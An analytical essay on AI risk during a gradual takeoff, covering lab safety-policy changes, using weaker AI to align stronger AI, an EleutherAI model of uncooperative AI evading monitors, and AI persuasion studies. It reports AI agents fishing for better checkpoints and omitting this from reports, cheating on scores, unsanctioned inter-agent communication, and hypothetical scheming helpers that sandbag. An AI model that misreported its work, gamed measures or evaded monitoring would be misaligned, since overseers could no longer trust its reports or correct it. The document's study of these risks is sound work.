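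Stix and colleagues similarly worry that, because experts define loss of control over AI in very different ways, people may raise the alarm over events that fall well short of it, and others may come to see the whole threat as speculative. Evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring about false alarms. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina in 1996, when people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha but the storm hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that season, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave again.

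The larger changes to safety policies have had more to do with competition. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any such decision. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead. Neither company argued that experience had shown the danger to be smaller, and a developer can loosen a commitment because it expects competitors to continue, even if it is as worried as before.

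OpenAI has also broken up or reorganised several teams that worked on long-term safety. In 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that the company had moved the members of another of these teams to other roles and made its leader "chief futurist". In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. That team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks.

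OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told the technology site TNW on August 18 that the company had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that the two accounts largely agree about the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team, now works on AI that improves itself.

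According to the report, OpenAI made the change while preparing to sell shares to the public, and described it as streamlining. There is also a reasonable safety argument for it. A central team can file warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner. But TNW points out that outsiders could hold a named team accountable for a decision about a dangerous model, which is harder when the work is spread across several teams.

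None of this is good evidence that OpenAI had grown complacent. The reorganisation followed its most serious incident, and in early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company classed as critical. To fit Vaughan's pattern, people would have to notice a departure from their own standards, see that no harm followed, and come to treat it as normal. The closest match is the unsanctioned communication among OpenAI's agents, which had gone on since May. The tests that led to the break-in continued despite it, but it isn't clear whether staff had accepted the behaviour or had failed to recognise how serious it was.

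### Worried in polls and relaxed at work

Public concern about AI in the United States has risen as more people have used it, which suggests that familiarity doesn't generally make people complacent. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT, to 50% in 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

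The rise does not prove that using AI makes people worry, since news coverage, fear for jobs and the summer's incidents could all have contributed. Americans are also unusually negative about AI. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people more excited about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervous in Europe and North America. But the polls rule out the simplest version of the habituation argument, at least for the United States, because several years of mostly harmless use have not made the public calm.

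People can worry about AI and still use it carelessly at work. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed before ChatGPT appeared, people had come to trust AI less and worry about it more as its use increased. Yet most employees who used it had skipped checks on its output. An accountant may fear what AI will do to the country in ten years and still paste today's summary into a report without reading it, because the summary is probably fine, the deadline is at five, and checking the summary would do nothing about the danger the accountant fears.

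People who make decisions about dangerous AI will be subject to both effects. A worried electorate makes it easier for a legislature to pass a law, but it doesn't help a tired engineer notice that the 51st request of the afternoon is different from the first 50. Public worry can also have less political effect than its level suggests. Moore's study of tweets shows that people can keep disliking something after they stop mentioning it, and a politician who has heard the same concern about AI for years may not treat it as a reason to act now.

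### Two kinds of warning before Covid-19

Infectious disease offers a comparison, because countries had experienced different outbreaks before the COVID-19 pandemic. SARS, caused by a coronavirus, killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, most in East and Southeast Asia. MERS, caused by a deadlier but less contagious coronavirus, reached South Korea in 2015 with a traveller returning from the Middle East. It infected 186 people there, many in hospitals, and killed 38. The influenza pandemic of 2009 reached nearly every country but was far milder than governments had planned for.

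After MERS, South Korea changed its laws to let officials approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency and trace an infected person's contacts through phone and payment records. In late January 2020, when the country knew of only a handful of Covid cases, officials met with test manufacturers, and about a week later they approved the first kit. Taiwan, which had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019. By the end of 2020, about 900 people had died of Covid in South Korea and seven in Taiwan, compared with around 65,000 in France.

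In 2009, the French government ordered 94 million doses of influenza vaccine, but only around 6 million people got vaccinated, and critics accused the health minister of wasting public money. The state's stock of surgical masks fell from about a billion at the time to about 117 million by early 2020. The United States handed out tens of millions of high-grade masks in 2009 and never fully replaced them.

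The mild pandemic was probably only part of the reason. Both countries were cutting spending, and France had decided to leave more of the stockpiling to employers and hospitals. Taiwan is an island, and people in East Asia were already more willing to wear masks. They also went through the 2009 pandemic but still remembered SARS, so a mild precursor may do the most harm where people have no memory of a worse one.

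South Korea's history makes the comparison more convincing. It had only three probable cases of SARS and no deaths, and in 2015 MERS caught its hospitals badly unprepared. The country made serious reforms after MERS killed people there, having learned much less from the harm SARS did elsewhere, even in neighbouring countries.

Research on near misses suggests why familiarity can lower vigilance. People underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015). Dillon calls this a resilient near miss because it seems to show that the system can cope. If people see the same event as a disaster that almost happened, they are more likely to take precautions next time. A real disaster can also reassure people it spares. *Freezing-Rain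 Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026) describes research on the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had escaped substantial damage tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks.

Describing a near miss better has only a limited effect on people's caution. In an experiment on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who had heard of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who had heard nothing. According to Sandman, stressing how close the disaster came merely brings people back to about the level of caution they would have had with no information. He makes an exception for very vivid events. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant killed nobody, and the industry saw it as proof that its safety systems worked, but it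 frightened the public so much that most people saw it as proof of the danger.

The July break-in did little damage, which could be read as evidence that ordinary security copes with escaped AI. It could also be read as a warning, because agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more damage. Investigators can influence which reading prevails by stating which safeguards worked and where the company was lucky.

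A frightening precursor is also not enough if the preparation it prompts isn't maintained. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, most of them in and around Toronto, and Ontario afterwards stockpiled about 55 million high-grade masks. By 2017 most of the province's emergency supplies had expired, and it had not replaced them. South Korea's new legal powers stayed in force without anyone having to stay worried, but Ontario had to pay for new masks every few years to keep its stockpile usable. The safety commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September are more like the masks, because they will last only as long as the companies and the president still care about them.

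## Using weaker AI to make stronger AI safe

Ontario let its masks expire because replacing them was a recurring chore. Weaker AI could do much of this kind of upkeep, and much of the harder work of making its successors safe. Many people who welcome a gradual takeoff do so mainly for this reason.

Suppose a developer has used one model, A, for a year without serious trouble and is training a stronger one, B. Copies of A can search hospitals' and power companies' software for security holes, so that engineers can close them before anyone uses B to break in. A can also write tests for B, check B's actions for signs of cheating, and run experiments on training methods that might make B more honest. If B passes the tests, it takes over A's work and helps prepare for a still stronger model, C.

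This works only if A is good enough at the work, and either trustworthy or unable to sabotage it without getting caught. People also have to be able to tell A's good work from its bad work. And A needs enough computers to do enough of the work before one of its successors becomes dangerous.

Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, set out the case as they thought OpenAI's leaders saw it, though neither of them worked there or fully accepted the conclusion. Their example was using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. On this view, building an AI that helps with alignment is much easier than solving alignment, and checking alignment research is much easier than doing it. If today's models pose no threat to humanity, they should be able to help build a slightly better assistant that poses none either. This stops working if capabilities jump suddenly,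 because the last safe assistant is then far weaker than the system it has to help align. Hadshar and Lintz therefore thought continuous progress would help even if takeoff was fairly quick.

They also argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems. If so, it could make sense to reach takeoff sooner in order to make it longer. A commenter guessed that this would mean trading about six months before takeoff for three months during it, so a month of takeoff would have to be worth more than two ordinary months. Another commenter estimated that a month of takeoff was worth ten ordinary months for alignment research.

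*Alignment is not solved* aims for a model that is as good as people are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. In an essay on automating this research, Carlsmith calls such a model an "alignment MVP", after a company's first "minimum viable product". As in the basin argument, nobody then has to align a superintelligence directly. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP and then work much faster.

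Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, safe access to capable AI helps people handle the next system. Carlsmith most fears scenarios in which the first loop speeds up while safety still depends on humans, who are slow and few.

### Work that people can check

A developer can improve an AI that does research only if someone can tell whether its research is good. Carlsmith thinks this is much easier to judge for some kinds of alignment research than for others.

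| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | See whether the score went up | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Ordinary science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training against visible cheating only hides it |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

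People have a good record of judging ordinary science but a poor record of settling arguments about philosophy or the distant future. Carlsmith is therefore fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Such experiments even have some advantages over those in biology or physics, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun the experiment at computer speed.

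The experimental work could then improve the methods people use to check the conceptual work. For example, researchers can have one AI argue for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one, and see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks correctly. They can slip subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. They can also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark, which gives some evidence about how it will behave on problems nobody can mark.

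*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, argues that automating alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if the AI researchers have no hidden aims. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. If AI agents run 500 sound experiments on a new model, somebody still has to judge whether the results together show that the model is safe to release, and no experiment settles that beforehand.

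A mistake in that judgment may also be harder to correct than a mistake in capabilities research. A developer whose training run fails can start again, as Carlsmith notes, but one that wrongly concludes a dangerous model is safe may not get a second chance. Copies of the same model are poor reviewers of each other, because if one misses a flaw, the others probably will too.

### Research without a known answer

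Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* how well AI can invent something new in its own field. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to devise something as good as a training method that human researchers had recently published. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

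Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the starting point, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's figure is 35%, but its method made training significantly slower, and adjusting for that removes most of the advantage.

Both models overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would sometimes produce a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that these runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. This may matter more for safety research than the low scores, because an assistant is meant to save people time, and a person would have to check everything reported by one that overstates its results.

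Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably learned the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so AI still has difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two human-written papers that were not yet public and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The human authors then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

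The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the human authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

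The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the faults that the human authors found later. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text, but they needed to redesign the experiments. This gives some support to Hadshar and Lintz's claim that checking research is easier than doing it, but if an assistant can find a fault and not fix it, people still have to do the hardest part.

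Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. But another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all the same failures, so they probably weren't due to one weak model or a badly designed set-up.

### Safety research with a score

AI has done far better at safety research when it had a number to improve. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles the one people will face with superhuman AI. A weak model labels examples, making mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The score is

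(student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another of their methods worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

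The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On math questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that the scarce skill in alignment research will be designing measures that AI can optimize without exploiting their flaws.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical task of reducing ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to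 4.7 times larger.

The agents' best methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

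Anthropic has run the closest thing so far to a test of the whole loop. It had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of the gap in the released version of Opus.

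A weaker model can therefore repair known faults in a stronger one, at least when good tests for those faults exist. Anthropic did not check whether the repair lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to please its grader during that kind of training. Some faults are also too rare or too new to have a test, and these may matter most in a dangerous system.

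Opus 4.8 produced both the rejected papers in July and the successful repairs in August, so the difference in results came mostly from the task. Having a score to improve helped a great deal, but it can't explain all of the difference, because Epoch AI's models had one too. The agents in the August study mostly refined methods that humans had already published, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used a single known technique. Alignment research requires improving known approaches, finding new ones, and deciding what would count as success. Present AI seems good at the first when it has a reliable measure, and much worse at the other two.

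### Helpers with something to hide

When AI helpers have misbehaved so far, they have mostly cut corners. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to search about 1,600 of the model's own transcripts from the August study, and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the search had caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning. AISI and OpenAI both expect such reasoning to become less revealing.

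Carlsmith points out that a scheming helper could hide flaws in its research, or hold back good ideas while appearing to do its best. People would need much stricter checks, since a reviewer who catches honest mistakes may miss deliberately hidden ones. The helper's record in other sciences would also be less reassuring, because a schemer could work well on biology and badly on alignment.

Carlsmith sees three ways around this. Scheming might not arise in the systems people want to use, or researchers might learn to detect and prevent it. People might also get useful safety research out of schemers by checking every result. Carlsmith finds this last option frightening, and it would work best where results are easy to check.

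Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as the best humans, and would eventually need to, because it would want its successors to share its aims. If so, developers will probably have an AI capable of helping with alignment research for at least a while before they lose control, though they might still fail to get honest work out of it in that time.

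### Two pools of labour

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a mathematical model of how this contest might develop. It divides the work that AI does on building future AI into two pools: cooperative work, which tends to make the next generation easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which tends to make it harder. Work is sorted by task, so an AI that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

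The uncooperative pool grows through leakage, when people or cooperative AI accidentally build something uncooperative, for example by rewarding a model for cheating they didn't notice. It also grows when uncooperative systems pass their tendencies on to their successors. Developers shrink it by detecting and fixing misbehaviour. EleutherAI assumes there is no leakage in the other direction, because neglect rarely makes a system more cooperative.

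Let *u* be the uncooperative share of AI labour and *k* the rate at which cooperative work leaks. Let *g* be how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and *f* the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. Once AI does nearly all the work, the uncooperative part of new production is

(1 − *f*) × [*k*(1 − *u*) + *gu*]

In the brackets, *k*(1 − *u*) is new leakage and *gu* is reproduction, and repair removes the same fraction of each. If *g* is 1 and all repaired work becomes cooperative, the share stops changing at

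*u* = (1 − *f*)*k* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)*k*]

EleutherAI's central estimate of *k* is 6.2%, and *f* ends up at about 19%, which gives 21%. The full model also assumes that developers discard 70% of the work they catch, for instance by blocking a model's output. The cooperative pool then gains less from each repair, and *u* settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it chose that threshold somewhat arbitrarily.

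The starting share is only 5%. It rises partly because AI takes over more of the work of building AI, so the uncooperative pool's reproduction has more influence on the next generation. That influence is small at first because people still do most of the work. If developers kept fixing about 28% of misbehaviour, as they do now, *u* would reach roughly 16%. But that fraction falls as systems become more complex and uncooperative ones develop ways to evade detection. In the model, the share of misbehaviour that developers can see is *m*/(*m* + *e*), where *m* is the stock of monitoring methods and *e* is the stock of things that defeat them.

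Any one of four changes would bring the final share below 10%.

| What changes | How much it has to change |
|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | About half the central estimate |
| Reproduction of uncooperative AI | About 30% less effective than that of cooperative AI |
| Monitoring | About three times as much, or three times as effective |
| Repair of known misbehaviour | About six times as fast |

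Leakage and reproduction depend mostly on luck, because developers can do little about them except through monitoring and repair. Faster repair soon stops helping, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Even extremely fast repair leaves about 8%. Increasing monitoring is a more promising investment, and EleutherAI concludes that developers currently spend too little on safety.

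Several of the numbers are guesses. EleutherAI assumed *g* was 1 because it had no good evidence either way. It also assumed that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring, and says it has no strong reason to choose a factor of 2 over 10. The starting share of 5% comes from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and a guess that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. The leakage rate follows from that share and the assumption that AI will leak as often as people do.

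The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. A model that deletes a user's file today does not usually make its successor more likely to do so. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative pool would end at around 1.5%, far below the threshold. But if some uncooperative systems were much better than others at passing on their tendencies, they would dominate the pool and the risk would be greater. EleutherAI also ran many simulations with random values for the uncertain numbers, and the pool stayed below 10% in 35% of them. That percentage depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose for those values, so it is weak evidence about the real odds.

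The model is more useful for showing how the parts interact. In the central case, the uncooperative share does not pass 10% until about 1.4 years after AI starts to do more of the work than people. Observed misbehaviour usually rises along with real misbehaviour, so developers would often get some warning. Of the simulated futures in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI and human labour were equal, 60% ended safely, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. But for every safe path there was an unsafe one that looked almost the same, so a low observed rate could not prove that things were going well.

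A slower takeoff helps to the extent that repair depends on things that don't speed up with AI, such as people's decisions. The speed of takeoff cancels out of the equations because EleutherAI measures everything against the growth of AI labour, but it can still affect the repair rate. That rate is roughly the time AI labour takes to double (about five months) divided by the time developers take to halve a known kind of misbehaviour (about four months). If AI labour doubled twice as fast while repairs took as long as before, the repair rate would halve, and in this model any rate below the central one leads to a complete takeover by uncooperative AI.

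### One workforce, two uses

The same AI labour can make AI safer or more capable. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Cotra says that once AI can automate AI research, there may be only about twelve months before superintelligence that nobody can control. She says that in that time companies would have to move a great deal of AI labour from improving AI to protecting people from it. That labour would work on alignment, find and fix weaknesses in software, speed up the detection of new diseases, and help people agree on what to do.

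Cotra doesn't think the idea is absurd. Cars helped criminals get away and helped the police chase them, though society had decades to adjust to cars. She also warns that AI might become very good at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, including safety research. People would then have a warning but no useful help from AI. Some protections, such as vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment, take years to build however capable AI is, so she wants governments to start now.

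Her most practical worry is that companies won't do what they say. All the leading developers plan to use AI to make AI safe, but according to 80,000 Hours none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to this. Their current staffing is not encouraging either. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Those figures don't include AI labour, which the companies could divide quite differently.

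AI development has already sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic said in early November that it might soon reach what its safety policy defines as dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's evidence as showing that it already had.

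More AI labour does not by itself help safety catch up with capabilities. Suppose the next dangerous system takes 100 units of capabilities work to build and 30 units of safety work to handle. A developer that puts 5% of its labour into safety will have done about 5 of those 30 units by the time the system is built. If AI makes the whole workforce ten times as productive, the system is built in a tenth of the time, but the developer has still done only about 5 units of safety work. To finish both kinds of work at the same time, it has to put 30/130 of its labour, or about 23%, into safety.

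The necessary share is larger if AI helps more with capabilities than with safety, which it may do because capabilities research has more measurable targets. If AI doubled the productivity of capabilities work only, the developer would need to put 37.5% of its labour into safety. But some safety research also makes AI more useful commercially. Companies can't sell a programming assistant that cheats, and as Carlsmith notes, if they want to automate biology or business strategy, they need ways to check work that people can't easily judge. They will pay for that part of safety research anyway, but they have much less commercial reason to look for faults that customers would never notice.

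A developer that raised its safety share from 5% to 23% would also take longer to build its next system. A system that would have taken twelve months would take almost fifteen, and a rival two months behind that kept its share at 5% would finish first.

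## What AI does to public knowledge and agreement

A developer that fears losing its lead would find it easier to spend more on safety if its rival agreed to do the same. To make such a deal, both would have to believe the danger is real, have some idea of what would happen without the deal, and be able to check that the other was keeping it. A legislature that wants to restrain both developers needs much the same things, along with voters who accept its account of the facts. Weaker AI is already changing what people believe, how well they can foresee events, and how they negotiate.

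### Kokotajlo's fear of persuasion tools

Kokotajlo warns in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the point of no return might come while AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion. In this scenario, politics has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Powerful factions have the best persuasion tools because they have the most money and data, and they use those tools to control what officials pay attention to. The people trying to reduce the risk may also have fallen out with each other or become worse at judging what is true.

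The tools Kokotajlo has in mind include algorithms that choose what people read, chatbots, and programs that coach a human persuader. They could improve early because persuasion doesn't require general intelligence and software can learn from millions of conversations what works on whom. Factions would use them to persuade outsiders and to make their own members more committed. Kokotajlo expected gradual change and did not think AI would drive the world insane. But even a modest loss of shared judgement would matter if it came just as governments had to recognise an unfamiliar danger and cooperate against it.

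For this to happen, AI has to persuade well, reach people in ordinary life, have lasting effects and make existing believers less likely to change their minds. The evidence that AI persuades well is much stronger than the evidence for the other three conditions.

### Better than champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The participants then chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to change their minds, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those from chats about a non-political topic.

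| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Many later studied the AI that had beaten them for two four-hour sessions, but still could not match it. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

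AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's information that was false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. This supports Kokotajlo's doubt that the truth will win if everyone has better tools for arguing.

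Kokotajlo's expectation that data about individuals would give factions an advantage has less support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting studies. One found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, but a larger one found only small benefits. Argyle et al. (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. A party with detailed records on every voter may therefore gain little over a party that just uses a good commercial model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven such models from four companies and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though some did much better than others.

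The effects also faded. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Hackenburg's participants had signed up for conversations that typically lasted about 15 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for eight more weeks. One group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted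 naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

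The shift of one percentage point could easily be chance, although a more sensitive measure based on three questions did detect a small effect.

The covert assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity explains only part of why it persuaded people less than the open conversation did. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who encountered the assistant's argument by 51 percentage points. If those people account for the whole effect, the effect on them was about twice the average, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in an answer about something else seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

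The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the covert arguments were already weeks old by the time their effect was measured. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. If the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, its effect after three weeks would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

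The experiment is good evidence that a company can't swing public opinion within two months just by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. The company might also lose customers, since people with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. However, a one-point effect could still decide a close election, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to.

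The result is also weak evidence about officials and people who seek out political argument. Velez and colleagues note that only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. A legislator's assistant who uses AI to summarise bills could be influenced by it every day. The few people who will decide what to do about a dangerous AI system could be much more exposed to such influence than the average user.

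### Correcting false beliefs

AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A later review, cited by Velez and colleagues, found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The open conversation about UBI moved views somewhat less, by 0.36 standard deviations.

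Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI was about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as out of them. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at talking people into them. The truth can therefore have an advantage in these conversations, but this depends on how developers and users instruct the model, because the audience does not reliably notice falsehoods.

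*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which participants discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. The AI made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. This counts against Kokotajlo's idea that factions would use AI to harden their own members' views, though not decisively. People who are already certain have little room to become more so, and a short conversation is weak evidence about the effect of years with an assistant that always takes their side. A general loss of confidence might not help either, because it could make the public slower to accept that a real danger exists.

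Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in his 2021 scenario. AI persuasion seems powerful, but so far it has had few opportunities to influence people. That could change if people start to discuss politics with AI more often.

### Forecasting world events

Governments also need forecasts, and AI can now help make them about as well as skilled people can. The most demanding comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about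 one-off events.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that steadily improving AI systems were competing against fixed human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions with known answers are short-term.

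Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the first problem, because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which could easily have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places. In a separate Metaculus contest open to the public, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

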